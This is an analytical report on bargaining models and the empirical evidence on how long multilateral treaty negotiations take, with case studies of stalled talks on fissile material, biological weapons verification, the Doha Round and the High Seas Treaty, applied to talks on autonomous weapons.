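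Private information does not always cause delay. Theorists have shown that agreement comes almost immediately if one side makes all the offers, only the other side has a secret, both know that a deal is worth having, and delay does them very little harm. Long delays are possible when both sides have secrets. Abreu and Gul, whose work Fearon cites, found that if each party is unsure whether the other is obstinate, almost any bargaining procedure turns into a war of attrition as the time between offers shrinks.

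### Why old stalls are harder to end

The hazard can also fall because the easy cases end first, as it did among the ten invented negotiations. Suppose half of all stalled negotiations involve flexible parties and end at a rate of 0.5 a year, while the other half involve stubborn parties and end at 0.05 a year. An outside observer can't tell them apart at the start. These rates are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

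| Years since the stall began | Still unresolved | Flexible share of those | Hazard per year | Average further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.28 | 11 years |
| 5 | 43% | 10% | 0.09 | 18 years |
| 10 | 31% | 1% | 0.05 | 20 years |

After five years, nine in ten of the remaining stalls are stubborn, and the average further wait has risen from 11 years to 18, even though no negotiator in this example has hardened their position.

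A falling hazard in real data is therefore weak evidence that positions harden with time. The reason for the fall does not affect a forecast made from duration alone, but it matters a great deal to a mediator. Pushing parties to settle early would prevent positions from hardening, but would do nothing for a dispute that was hard to settle from the first day.

### Waiting for a bigger pie

Negotiators may all do better by waiting when the total gain from an agreement fluctuates over time, as it does in Merlo and Wilson's models (1995, 1998). Eraslan and Merlo later found that in this setting a unanimity rule is always efficient, whereas a majority may settle too early. Miettinen and Vanberg discuss both results in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023).

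For example, suppose three parties could share 10 today or 14 next year, after which the gain stops growing. With a discount factor of 0.9, next year's 14 is worth 12.6 now, or 4.2 for each party on average. Under unanimity, a party proposing to settle today must give each of the other two 4.2. That leaves it only 1.6, so it does better by waiting. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one partner, so it gives that partner 4.2, keeps 5.8 and settles at once. The third party gets nothing, and the group as a whole ends up with 2.6 less than if it had waited.

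For treaty talks, this would mean that a long stall can end suddenly when outside events make an agreement more valuable, and that how long it has lasted is a poor guide to how much longer it will last. A forecaster would need to watch for such events, which could include a new technology for checking compliance or a disaster that frightens governments. This kind of delay is also not an argument against the consensus rule, because the parties are right to wait.

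### Commitments and the unanimity rule

The parties in Rubinstein's model cannot commit themselves in advance to refusing certain offers. The economist Thomas Schelling had pointed out in the 1950s that real negotiators routinely do this. A minister can promise voters never to accept less than a certain amount, or a government can send a delegate whose instructions allow only certain terms. The Russian delegation's reported lack of instructions to negotiate in Geneva was a commitment of this type, whether or not it was genuine.

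If both parties bind themselves to their demands, they can easily end up in conflict. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) studies negotiators who can bind themselves at a small cost. When commitments never fail, plausible outcomes include one side taking everything and a high probability of conflict.

Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, extended the idea to three or more parties and compared voting rules. Their game repeats the same steps in every round:

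1. Each party announces the smallest share it will accept.
2. Each announcement becomes binding with the same fixed probability, independently of the others. If it fails, the party is free to take any offer. A public promise might fail, for example, because new facts give the government an excuse to drop it.
3. Everyone sees which commitments held.
4. Chance picks one party to propose a division, and the rest vote.
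5. If too few vote yes, a new round begins with new announcements, and the pie loses some value.

Under unanimity, the model always has an equilibrium with delay in which parties do not change their strategy in response to earlier rounds. With three parties, a discount factor of 0.9 and commitments that hold half the time, each party in the aggressive equilibrium demands about 45 percent of the pie. Two such demands leave the third party about 10 percent, which is too little for it to accept, so a deal is possible only when at most one commitment holds, which happens in half the rounds. A party could make agreement more likely by asking for less, but it would have to go down to 27 percent, which is no more than it can expect by waiting.

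The parties might instead each ask for a third, which would allow immediate agreement. But when one party's commitment fails, the proposer can give that party slightly less than a third and keep the difference. Another party will then be tempted to raise its own demand to get that difference. If commitments hold half the time, the higher demand succeeds twice as often as it backfires, so demands of a third will not last. They are stable only if commitments hold at least 63 percent of the time. Miettinen and Vanberg's formula puts the threshold at about 92 percent for ten parties and about 99.5 percent for the CCW's 128. Below the threshold, every equilibrium of this kind involves delay. In the 2023 version of their paper, they also prove that even the shortest delay possible in equilibrium grows with the number of parties.

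Under any other voting rule, even one that requires the consent of all parties but one, the parties agree immediately. The proposer doesn't need everyone's consent, so it leaves out whoever demands the most. The parties therefore undercut each other until nobody demands more than it would get by waiting. The agreement may be very unequal. With three parties, majority rule and a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer keeps 70 percent, one partner gets 30 percent and the third party gets nothing.

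An all-but-one rule would not necessarily end the deadlock in Geneva, because Russia and the United States could still block a text together. More importantly, the parties in the model disagree only about how to divide something they all want. The model leaves out the possibility that a majority adopts something harmful to those who voted against it, which Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge as an important caveat. At a treaty conference, an outvoted state can also refuse to join. Testing whether real assemblies with fewer vetoes decide faster requires legislative records.

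Meeting more often helps in this model. When rounds follow each other closely, a commitment is unlikely to fail before the next one, so an aggressive demand rarely benefits the party making it. Immediate agreement becomes possible again, though not certain, since the aggressive equilibrium still exists. The result also assumes that parties can renew their commitments however soon the next round comes, which seems too quick for governments that need months to approve new instructions.

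### What a party can get elsewhere

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton showed in 1988 that in a game like Rubinstein's, an outside option changes the terms only if it is worth more than the share its holder would get by bargaining. This is known as the outside option principle. With a discount factor of 0.9, the responder gets 47 percent by bargaining. If it could get 30 percent elsewhere, the terms stay the same, because the proposer knows the responder would rather stay. If it could get 60 percent elsewhere, the proposer offers exactly 60 and keeps 40. In both cases the parties agree immediately.

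The principle assumes that a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it at the table. Binmore and colleagues report that if a party may instead leave after the other side rejects its offer, several outcomes become possible, and a threat to leave works in some of them but isn't believed in others. With private information, an outside option can even harm its holder. Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, studied a seller who can break off talks and sell on the open market. Buyers who place a low value on the good can then no longer prove it by waiting, and eager buyers no longer accept the seller's offers immediately.

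In a war of attrition, a government that does well under the status quo loses little by waiting, so it can hold out longer even if it has no alternative to the talks. The states opposed to rules on autonomous weapons are in that position because they can keep developing the weapons while diplomats meet. The supporters' alternative to the talks is a separate treaty outside the CCW. By the outside option principle, this alternative should affect the terms in Geneva only if supporters value a treaty without Russia and the United States more than whatever those two would accept.

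With more than two parties, those who hold out also risk exclusion. Fearon argued that this works like extra impatience, since the deal may go ahead without them. France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area between themselves when talks with Britain stalled over the Single European Act, a 1980s treaty to complete the common market. The threat was credible, and Britain would have lost by being left out. The threat of exclusion is much weaker against a state whose participation is the whole point of the agreement, or one that would be happy to stay out.

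### What the models predict

| Model | More parties | Everyone has a veto | Better alternatives | Hazard as the stall ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating offers, full information | Covers two parties only | Both must agree, yet there is no delay | Change the terms only if better than the bargained share | Talks end in the first round |
| War of attrition, known costs | Risk of exclusion may shorten the stall | Exclusion is no threat to a party with a veto | A comfortable status quo lengthens the stall | Constant |
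| War of attrition, hidden costs | As above | As above | As above, and the side that waits more cheaply wins | Falls |
| Waiting for a larger gain | No clear prediction | Parties wait when it pays, while majorities may settle too soon | Not covered | Depends on outside events |
| Commitments to reject low offers | Longer delay under unanimity, no effect otherwise | Causes delay | Not covered | Constant from round to round |

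The models differ most on how the number of parties affects delay. Adding states should shorten a stall by giving the others more ways to go ahead without a reluctant one, but under a consensus rule every state must agree. The number of parties should therefore matter mainly where each has a veto. A researcher who counts parties without recording the voting rule could easily find no effect, even if the commitment model is right.

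### When no agreement would benefit everyone

All these models assume that some agreement would leave every party better off than none, but sometimes no such agreement exists. Game theorists use the name Deadlock only for this case, although parties can be deadlocked in the ordinary sense while a good deal is available. The political scientist Kenneth Oye, whom Fearon quotes, advised scholars to consider this possibility "before puzzling over why a mutual interest was not realized". If no shared gain exists, the stall is not a failure of bargaining, and better chairing or a cleverer compromise will not end it. The stall can still be bad for people whose governments have no say in the matter.

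It is often hard to tell whether negotiators are holding out for better terms or prefer no agreement at all. The historian of arms control Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could conceivably have reached with Moscow. Fearon read the same period as a war of attrition, because Dulles and President Eisenhower regarded the arms race as costly. To distinguish the two cases, it helps to look at whether the parties holding out behave as if delay hurts them.

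Most signs suggest that Russia and the United States would not benefit from an agreement on autonomous weapons. If they really consider existing law sufficient, a binding protocol would leave them worse off and they lose nothing by waiting, so in a war of attrition they would never concede. They might also be exaggerating to get weaker terms, as a party would if the others couldn't see what it loses by waiting. Their acceptance of a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument doesn't settle the question, because it committed them to very little. If a protocol alone offers no shared gain, adding an offer on another subject they care about could create one.

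A deal that nobody can enforce has much the same effect as no deal. If states expect each other to cheat, Fearon argued, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and they may avoid talks or sign something vague. The United States and the Soviet Union spent six years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many on-site inspections the Soviets would allow. In July 1963 they turned to a narrower treaty that still allowed underground tests. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests without sending inspectors, and they signed the treaty within weeks.

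## How long do successful treaty negotiations take, and do more parties slow them?

Multilateral agreements take about three years on average from the first written proposal to signature. Trade agreements, many of which have only two parties, take a little over two years. Both averages leave out talks that produced no treaty, so they are too optimistic for a deadlocked negotiation. Researchers have also used the records behind these averages to test whether extra parties slow negotiations, a question on which the bargaining models give conflicting predictions.

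### Agreements on many subjects

Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, argued that scholars knew very little about how states negotiate treaties because nobody had collected data on many treaties at once. They built a dataset of 170 multilateral agreements on several subjects, recording how long each negotiation took, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. They measured the length of each negotiation from the first written proposal to signature.

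*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023) uses two averages from this dataset as a baseline for a forecast about AI. Multilateral agreements since 1945 took 2.9 years on average, and those that dealt with security and began with a great power's proposal took 3.2 years. The second group took only about four months longer, even though a bad security deal can do a state more harm.

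These averages would be higher if they included the years governments often spend talking before anyone puts a proposal in writing. Guest lists this omission as a limitation. For the High Seas Treaty, counting from a written proposal would probably have left out much of the working group's nine years of meetings.

*Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) tested several explanations for long talks on 168 of the agreements. When an international organisation made the first proposal, talks lasted longer for security agreements but were shorter for agreements on other subjects. A forecaster who pooled the two groups could easily have concluded that the first proposer makes no difference.

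Simonelli also tested whether the number of negotiating parties affects how long talks take, but her abstract reports an effect only for the first proposer. This is weak evidence that the number of parties matters little once a negotiation is multilateral. Her data contain no two-party agreements, so they cannot show whether two parties finish faster than three or more. Studies of trade deals allow that comparison and provide most of the evidence that extra parties slow talks.

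### Eighty-eight trade agreements

Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They counted any trade deal among a limited group of countries as regional, even if the countries were on different continents. Using newswires and newspapers, they measured the time from the day governments announced that they would negotiate to the day leaders announced a deal, which was often weeks or months before the signing ceremony. If the governments began with a joint pilot study, Moser and Rose counted from the start of the study, unless the talks depended on its outcome. They left out agreements whose start they could not date.

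The average negotiation took 28 months. To find out why some took much longer than others, they used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool that medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. The model gives the hazard of a deal at time t as:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The first part, h₀(t), is a baseline hazard that all negotiations share. It can rise or fall as talks get older, and the researcher does not have to assume its shape. The second part is a multiplier that depends on the features of each negotiation (the x's), such as the number of countries. The model estimates each coefficient β from the data. A negative coefficient means that the hazard falls as that feature increases, so the talks tend to last longer.

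| Feature of the negotiation | Coefficient | What it means for the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of partners (logarithm) | −0.642 | Doubling the partners cuts it by 36% |
| Partners from more than one region | −0.687 | About half that of a deal within one region |
| Trade as a share of GDP (logarithm) | 0.585 | Doubling the share raises it by 50% |
| Income per person (logarithm) | 0.245 | Doubling income raises it by 19% |

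Doubling the number of countries adds 0.693 to its natural logarithm. Multiplying 0.693 by the coefficient of −0.642 gives −0.445, and exp(−0.445) is 0.64. The hazard therefore falls by 36 percent with each doubling, whether from two countries to four or from four to eight. The cross-regional variable is either yes or no, so its hazard ratio is exp(−0.687), or 0.50.

If the hazard stays constant over time, as in the simplest war of attrition, cutting it by 36 percent makes talks 56 percent longer on average (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56). If two countries needed 24 months, four would need about 37. The estimate has a standard error of 0.13, so the true cut from doubling the number of parties could plausibly be between 24 and 46 percent.

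Countries that sold more to each other, relative to the size of their economies, finished negotiating no sooner than others. The partners' average population, the income gap between them, and the inclusion of services in the deal also made no measurable difference.

### Two parties against many

The data don't show clearly whether each extra party slows the talks or whether most of the slowdown comes from going from two parties to three. When Moser and Rose replaced the number of partners with a yes-or-no variable for two-party deals, those deals concluded at about 2.8 times the rate of the rest. This model fit the data almost as well as the original. When they included both variables, neither was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

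If every doubling of the number of parties slows negotiators by the same proportion, going from 64 states to 128 lengthens the talks by the same percentage as going from two to four. But if the main obstacle is having more than two parties, going from 64 to 128 might not lengthen them.

Trade blocs complicate the count of parties. The European Commission negotiates trade deals for all EU members, so a deal between the EU and one other country can have more than a dozen signatories but only two negotiating teams. Moser and Rose therefore added variables for deals that involved a bloc, the EU or the United States. With these included, the coefficient on the number of partners shrank to −0.504 and its standard error rose to 0.37, so the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They call their results robust, which is fair for the finding that cross-regional deals take longer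 but generous for the effect of the number of parties.

Mölders (2015) studied 107 trade agreements in *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* and advises governments that want a quick result to negotiate with one country instead of several. Mölders also associates longer negotiations with political constraints at home and with provisions that go beyond tariffs.

Every signatory of a trade deal has to consent to it, so trade data cannot separate the effect of an extra party from the effect of an extra veto. The data therefore cannot test the prediction of Miettinen and Vanberg's commitment model that extra parties cause delay only when everyone must agree.

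### The GATT rounds

Negotiations with dozens of separate delegations are rarer. The longest comparable series is the "rounds" in which countries cut tariffs together under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 agreement later succeeded by the World Trade Organization (WTO). The dates, participants and lengths in the table come from Moser and Rose. The tariff cuts are Martin and Messerlin's figures, which Moser and Rose reprinted in a column on their research.

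| Round | Dates | Participants | Length in months | Average tariff cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | April–October 1947 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| Annecy | April–August 1949 | 13 | 4 | 3% |
| Torquay | September 1950–April 1951 | 38 | 7 | 4% |
| Geneva II | January 1955–May 1956 | 26 | 16 | 3% |
| Dillon | September 1960–July 1962 | 26 | 22 | 4% |
| Kennedy | May 1964–June 1967 | 62 | 37 | 37% |
| Tokyo | September 1973–November 1979 | 102 | 74 | 33% |
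| Uruguay | September 1986–April 1994 | 123 | 91 | 38% |

The tariff cuts for the first five rounds are those of the United States alone.

Moser and Rose write that GATT rounds lengthened consistently with the number of participants. This is roughly true over the whole period, but not in the middle. Between Torquay and Geneva II, the number of participants fell from 38 to 26 while the length of the round more than doubled. The Dillon Round had the same 26 participants and took six months longer than Geneva II.

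Growth in the number of participants also cannot account for most of the increase in the length of trade talks. From the Geneva Round to the Uruguay Round, their number grew a little more than fivefold. By the formula for regional trade deals, that should have made the talks about three times as long, but they became fifteen times as long.

Later rounds tried to do more. The Kennedy, Tokyo and Uruguay rounds each cut tariffs by a third or more, compared with 3 or 4 percent in the four rounds before them. The Uruguay Round also brought in services and intellectual property and created the WTO. Membership became more varied too. Martin and Messerlin count 7 developing countries among 19 members at the end of the Geneva Round, and 88 among 125 at the end of the Uruguay Round. A discussion paper for the G20 (2015), a forum of large economies, adds that as the rounds lengthened, bargaining grew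 more complex and the results more far-reaching.

Nearly all these factors rose together over eight rounds, so no statistical method can separate their effects on the delay. In the Geneva Round, 23 governments cut tariffs deeply in half a year, which suggests that ambition alone does not explain the delay. But they started from high tariffs, and the easiest cuts were still available.

Sources also disagree about how long the rounds lasted. Martin and Messerlin give 10 months for the Dillon Round instead of 22, and 42 months for the Kennedy Round instead of 37. This is a concern for any trend fitted to only eight points, because the length of one round can change by more than half depending on who dated it.

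### Applying the trade formula to very large talks

The formula may not hold for groups as large as the 128 parties of the CCW or the 193 members of the United Nations. If it did, and a two-party deal took two years, a deal among 128 states would take 29 years, because going from 2 parties to 128 takes six doublings and 0.64 to the sixth power is about 0.07. A deal among 193 states would take 38 years. Both figures would double if the members came from more than one region.

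These numbers are not forecasts. The standard error, which looked modest for small groups, becomes enormous after six doublings, and the plausible range for 128 parties runs from about 10 years to more than 80. Where large negotiations have actually finished, the formula gives far too long a time:

| Negotiation | Parties | Length by the formula | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT, Geneva Round | 23 | 10 years | 6 months |
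| Council of Europe convention on AI | 57 states and the EU | 17 years | About 18 months, first draft to agreed text |
| GATT, Uruguay Round | 123 | 28 years | 7.6 years |
| High Seas Treaty | Open to 193 states | 38 years | 4.8 years, first session to adoption |

The comparison is slightly biased because all four of these negotiations succeeded, and very large talks that failed would look worse. It still shows that the effect of extra parties cannot keep compounding at the rate Moser and Rose estimated. Their data include no groups close to 128 signatories, because no regional trade agreement of their period was that large.

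Large conferences also work differently from trade deals. A chair drafts a single text for everyone to amend, and delegations form groups that negotiate jointly, so there can be far fewer distinct positions than states. At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, the supporters of a treaty mostly wanted similar things, and the mandate depended on what Russia and the United States would accept. Thirty more supporters would hardly have slowed the conference, though one more determined objector might have.

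### What the talks are about

The subject of a negotiation may matter as much as the number of parties. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) examined 198 trade negotiations since 1990. It treated each country's earlier trade agreements as a template showing what that country had already been willing to accept, then measured how far each new deal went beyond its members' templates. The paper calls this distance the deal's relative scope.

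The lengths varied widely. India and Sri Lanka reached a deal in 1998 after 26 days, while South Korea and Australia took almost 14 years. The median was about 21 months, but a minority of very long talks pulled the mean up to about two and a half years. A forecaster who treats the mean as typical will therefore overestimate how long most successful talks take and underestimate how long the longest talks can last.

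Lechner and Wüthrich found that ambitious deals slow down democracies in particular. They argue that voters can't easily tell how an unfamiliar provision will affect them, and democratic leaders have to worry about the reaction. Leaders respond by demanding exceptions, which take time to negotiate. During the talks on the North American Free Trade Agreement in the early 1990s, for example, Canada insisted on a provision letting it screen large foreign investments, and some disputes lasted into the final hours.

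In Lechner and Wüthrich's 2016 draft, the hardest subjects for democracies were services, investment, intellectual property and product standards. The version published in 2018 listed only the first three. In that version, demands for something new on an additional tenth of the template's provisions were associated with about 279 more days of talks among democracies, and with no clear change among other groups.

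Another result differs between the two versions. In the draft, a large difference between the countries' templates made them less likely to open talks but had no effect on how long the talks lasted. In the published article, it also made the talks longer. Both versions used 198 negotiations, so the change presumably comes from how the model was built. A forecaster who had read only the draft would have dismissed a factor that the published article treats as one of its two main results. Findings that appear in only one version deserve less trust than those that appear in both.

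Rules on autonomous weapons would be new commitments for almost every government, so their relative scope would be very high. The trade results would predict slow talks even among a small group. It is less clear that the same mechanism would apply, because it depends on voters, and trade deals directly affect many people's jobs and prices.

How long an agreement is meant to last also seems to affect how long it takes to negotiate. Fearon's war of attrition model implies that governments will hold out longer over terms that will bind them for longer. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested this on a random sample of agreements from different fields. Agreements with no expiry date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were short-term for other reasons. This fits Fearon's model, but it would also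 happen if governments tended to put expiry dates on modest agreements that would have been quick to negotiate anyway. Simonelli also tested the planned lifetime of agreements, and does not mention an effect among her main results.

### The talks that produced no treaty

All these researchers started from existing agreements, so their samples leave out negotiations that produced no treaty. Moser and Rose, for instance, used the WTO's list of signed deals. The GATT table likewise ends with the Uruguay Round because the Doha Round, which opened in 2001, has never reached a comprehensive deal. A few researchers have looked for trade negotiations that produced no treaty.

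Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, traced every attempt by the United States or Canada to negotiate a preferential trade agreement between 1980 and 2020, using press releases, archived government websites and leaked diplomatic cables. An attempt counted if the governments announced negotiations and then held at least one round. Of the 68 attempts, 46 percent failed.

| | Successful or ongoing | Failed |
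|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 37 | 31 |
| Average length | 21.8 months | 36.6 months |
| Average number of parties | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| Share of all months spent negotiating | 42% | 58% |

The failed talks lasted about 15 months longer on average than the others. Almost all of them failed before an agreement was signed, so a dataset of signed treaties leaves out nearly all of this slower group. The only agreement that governments signed and then did not ratify was the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, from which the United States withdrew in 2017.

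Konken counted talks as failed if the parties had not met for at least 18 months and there was no sign that they meant to meet within the next 12. This rule can misclassify talks that later resume. Canada and the European Free Trade Association, a group of four countries outside the EU, opened talks in 1998, paused them from 2000 to 2006 over issues such as access to Canada's shipbuilding market, and reached a deal in 2007. A researcher applying the rule in 2003 would have recorded a failure. Konken knows of no other agreement in the data that governments revived after such a long gap.

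The failure rate is lower in a broader sample. The *Trade Bargaining Dataset* lists 260 trade negotiations involving 23 Indo-Pacific countries from 1980 to 2020. Of these, 57 were still under study. Among the rest, governments had signed 122 agreements, were still negotiating 32 and had abandoned 49. Of the negotiations that had ended, 29 percent had failed. Some of the 32 open negotiations may have been dormant for years, and Konken would have counted those as failures, which could explain part of the gap between the two rates. *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?* (Konken and Lee 2021), an earlier paper on the United States and Canada, put the failure rate at 50 percent for trade agreements and 33 percent for investment treaties, which have two parties and are narrower in scope.

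Leaving out failed talks can also distort the estimated effect of extra parties. Failed talks in Konken's data had, on average, almost three times as many parties as the rest, although a few huge negotiations, one with 51 parties, pull that average up. If large groups are more likely to give up, and the slowest give up most often, the large groups that do sign a treaty are quicker than large groups in general. Moser and Rose would then have underestimated how much extra parties slow negotiations. The evidence for this is only suggestive. When Konken controlled for other factors, multilateral talks still seemed more likely to fail, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

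After 113 months and 12 rounds of joint talks with four Central American countries, Canada ended the negotiation and pursued a deal with Honduras alone. A list of signed treaties would include the Canada-Honduras agreement but not the failed five-party talks.

The survival curve is a more serious problem for forecasters. Every negotiation in a list of signed treaties ended in a treaty, so the share still unresolved must fall to zero by the time the slowest one finishes, even if half of all negotiations never end. The curve also makes old talks look promising, because every case still open after eight years went on to succeed. A diplomat who used it to judge a deadlock would conclude that waiting always leads to a treaty.

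A simple calculation corrects part of the error. Suppose 80 percent of successful trade talks finish within three years (an invented figure). If 46 percent of attempts fail, the chance that a new attempt produces a deal within three years is 80 percent of 54 percent, or 43 percent. The correction should be larger for a negotiation that has already lasted several years, because a larger share of the attempts still open by then will fail.

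Moser and Rose's sample ends in 2009, so it includes talks that opened in 2006 only if they finished within about three years. Leaving out the slower talks also pushes the 28-month average down, even as an estimate for successful talks alone.

Governments also choose their trade partners, and Lechner and Wüthrich found that countries with similar templates are more likely to open negotiations. Trade talks therefore begin with better odds than talks in a forum like the CCW, whose members did not join it to agree on autonomous weapons. The failure rate for trade talks is probably too low an estimate for talks in such forums, at least if failure means producing no binding text.

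Outside trade and investment, few comparable counts are available for this correction. Guest looked hard for data on what share of proposed international agreements governments go on to make, found none, and was more than 90 percent confident that nobody had published a good dataset.

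## How long do stalled treaty talks stay stalled?

Lists of signed treaties leave out the talks that got stuck. The opposite approach is to start from well-known deadlocks and see how each one turned out. Of nine such cases since the 1990s, two started moving again after five to seven years, and governments gave up on another after about sixteen months. Three have been stuck for more than eighteen years. The other three stalled in December 2024 or later, so it is too early to know how long they will last.

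In the table, a stall begins when delegates stopped moving towards a decision, usually at a collapsed session or a missed deadline. A historian could reasonably put several of these starting dates a year or more earlier or later.

| Talks | Began | Stalled | How they decide | Main obstacle | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on producing fissile material (Conference on Disarmament) | March 1995 | September 1996 | Consensus | Pakistan since 2009, other disputes before | No negotiations |
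| Verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention | September 1994 | July 2001 | Consensus | United States | Abandoned in November 2002 |
| UN comprehensive convention on terrorism | 2000 | Early 2002 | Consensus by custom | Who falls under the definition | No convention |
| Doha Round of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | November 2001 | July 2008 | Consensus | United States, India and China over farm trade | No overall deal |
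| WTO fisheries subsidies | November 2001 | April 2011 | Consensus | Exemptions for developing countries | Partial agreement in June 2022, talks on the rest due to restart in 2027 |
| High Seas Treaty | November 2004 | February 2006 | Consensus, with a vote as fallback | Who profits from marine genes | In force since January 2026 |
| Plastics treaty | March 2022 | December 2024 | Consensus in practice | United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers | Next session in March 2027 |
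| Pathogen-sharing annex to the pandemic agreement | May 2025 | May 2026 | Consensus in practice | Rival African and European models | Due in May 2027 |
| Shipping emissions framework | July 2023 | October 2025 | Two-thirds vote | United States and Saudi Arabia | New text due in April 2027 |

### Thirty years without a disarmament treaty

The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, negotiates arms treaties by consensus. It drafted the ban on chemical weapons in 1992 and the ban on nuclear tests in 1996, and has drafted no treaty since. The obvious next step was a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. Members had already agreed on a mandate to negotiate one in March 1995.

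The talks stayed stuck partly because a new obstacle appeared whenever an old one went away. Around 2000, China and Russia wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, which the United States refused. On 18 May 2006 the United States submitted a draft treaty on fissile material, according to Reaching Critical Will, but the draft lacked the compliance checks that many other members wanted. Four days later China and Russia submitted a batch of papers on weapons in space.

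The members came closest to a breakthrough in May 2009. A new American government had accepted the principle of verification, and the Conference adopted a programme of work that included negotiations on the treaty. Pakistan joined that consensus but refused to agree on the practical arrangements, and it has blocked the talks ever since. It objects that a ban on new production would leave India with the larger stock. Pakistan therefore prefers the stall to the treaty on offer, and there may be no version that both it and India would prefer to no deal.

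*Adoption of the 2013 annual report* (Irsten, 2013) records that Myanmar's foreign minister told the members in September 2013 that they were closing their 17th consecutive year of stalemate. By the same count, 2026 was the 30th.

Members of the Conference on Disarmament have kept meeting throughout the deadlock. In 2022 they formally recognised a "longstanding impasse" (NPT Briefing Book, *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament*, 2026). In 2025 they agreed on their work for the year within two weeks, for the first time since 1996, and the head of the UN office in Geneva praised them for it (UN Geneva, 2026).

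Members of the Conference on Disarmament had mostly re-established five discussion groups from the year before, with the same mandate. In its annual report, the Conference on Disarmament (2025) used the same sentence for four of the groups, which had discussed "areas of possible convergence related to the possible future work". Members could agree to only 16 of 32 requests from other states to attend. For 2026, the Conference adopted the same eight agenda items again.

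Opinions differ on whether the consensus rule is to blame. *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (APP, 2026) reports an August 2026 speech by the Conference's president, the Pakistani diplomat Tahir Hussain Andrabi. He argued that the Conference had negotiated landmark treaties under essentially the same rules, and that the fault lies with disagreement among its members. Andrabi was defending a rule that lets his own government block the fissile material treaty. He still has a point, because a rule that did not change in 1996 can't by itself explain why treaties stopped then. But the rule does let any one of the 65 members prolong the stall.

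### Two more security talks that never produced a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added inspections. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. The negotiating group worked by consensus, so the American rejection stopped the protocol. In November 2002 governments settled for annual expert meetings. That is a reasonable date for the end of the talks, although nobody formally cancelled the group's mandate. Twenty years later, in December 2022, the convention's members created a working group that took up verification again, but it has not led to a protocol.

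The UN talks on a comprehensive convention against terrorism are stuck on how to define terrorism. By early 2002, delegates had agreed on most of the text, but not on whether it should apply to armed struggle against foreign occupation, which many Muslim-majority states wanted to exempt, or on how to treat the actions of a state's own armed forces. The General Assembly could adopt the convention by vote, but the committee that handles it customarily works by consensus. In September 2024, world leaders again promised to revive the talks.

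A firm refusal can resolve a deadlock sooner by ending the negotiation, though without a treaty. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol so clearly that the talks ended within sixteen months. Nobody has rejected a terrorism convention outright, and it is still on the agenda after almost 25 years.

### How the high seas talks revived

The high seas working group first met in February 2006 and mostly exchanged views until June 2011, when two camps agreed to combine their different priorities.

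The European Union wanted protected areas and environmental assessments in international waters. Developing countries were more interested in marine genetic resources, the genes of deep-sea organisms, which companies may use to make drugs and other products. They feared that only countries with research ships and biotechnology companies would profit. Each camp had treated the other's priority as a distraction. Combining both subjects in one package, along with training and technology for poorer states, gave most members a reason to want a treaty. The United States, Russia and Japan were among the governments that doubted the oceans needed one. Because decisions were made by consensus, they could have stopped the process, but they would have had to do so publicly and nearly alone.

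A deadline also helped. At a 2012 summit in Rio de Janeiro, leaders promised to decide by September 2015 whether to start negotiating, and the General Assembly made that decision three months early.

The talks stalled again in August 2022, mainly over money. No company had yet earned much from these genes, and developing countries did not want to wait for payments that might never come. In March 2023 the richer states agreed to pay into a fund every year, whether or not anyone had made a profit, at a rate tied to their share of the treaty's running costs. This let both sides stop arguing about how much the genes might be worth.

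In 2011 the opponents faced a larger coalition, and in 2023 one side accepted a cost it could calculate. The opponents did not change their minds about the ocean in either case. The two breakthroughs came almost twelve years apart, so a stall can end long before countries agree on a treaty.

### How the WTO cut its agenda

Ministers opened the Doha Round in November 2001 with about twenty subjects and meant to finish by January 2005. They agreed to settle nothing until they had settled everything. In theory this lets a country accept a loss on farm tariffs in exchange for a gain on services, but one unresolved subject held up all the others. In July 2008 the talks collapsed over a mechanism that would let developing countries raise tariffs when farm imports surge, with the United States on one side and India and China on the other.

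WTO members made progress again by lowering their ambitions. In December 2011 ministers accepted that they could settle subjects one at a time, and two years later they adopted an agreement on simplifying customs procedures. In 2015 they agreed to end subsidies for farm exports but disagreed on whether the Doha mandate still applied. Members have never formally closed the round. Trade β Blog's *WTO agriculture negotiations from 2021* (2025), a running timeline of the farm talks, still needed updating in late November 2026.

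Fisheries subsidies were one of the original subjects of the WTO's Doha talks. Governments subsidize their fishing fleets in ways that encourage overfishing, and an ambitious deal would have limited subsidies for building up oversized fleets. In April 2011 the chair of the talks reported almost no convergence on the main issues. Movement came from outside the WTO in 2015, when the United Nations adopted a development goal that called for ending the most harmful subsidies by 2020. In December 2017, trade ministers meeting in Buenos Aires gave negotiators a new mandate that drew on that goal.

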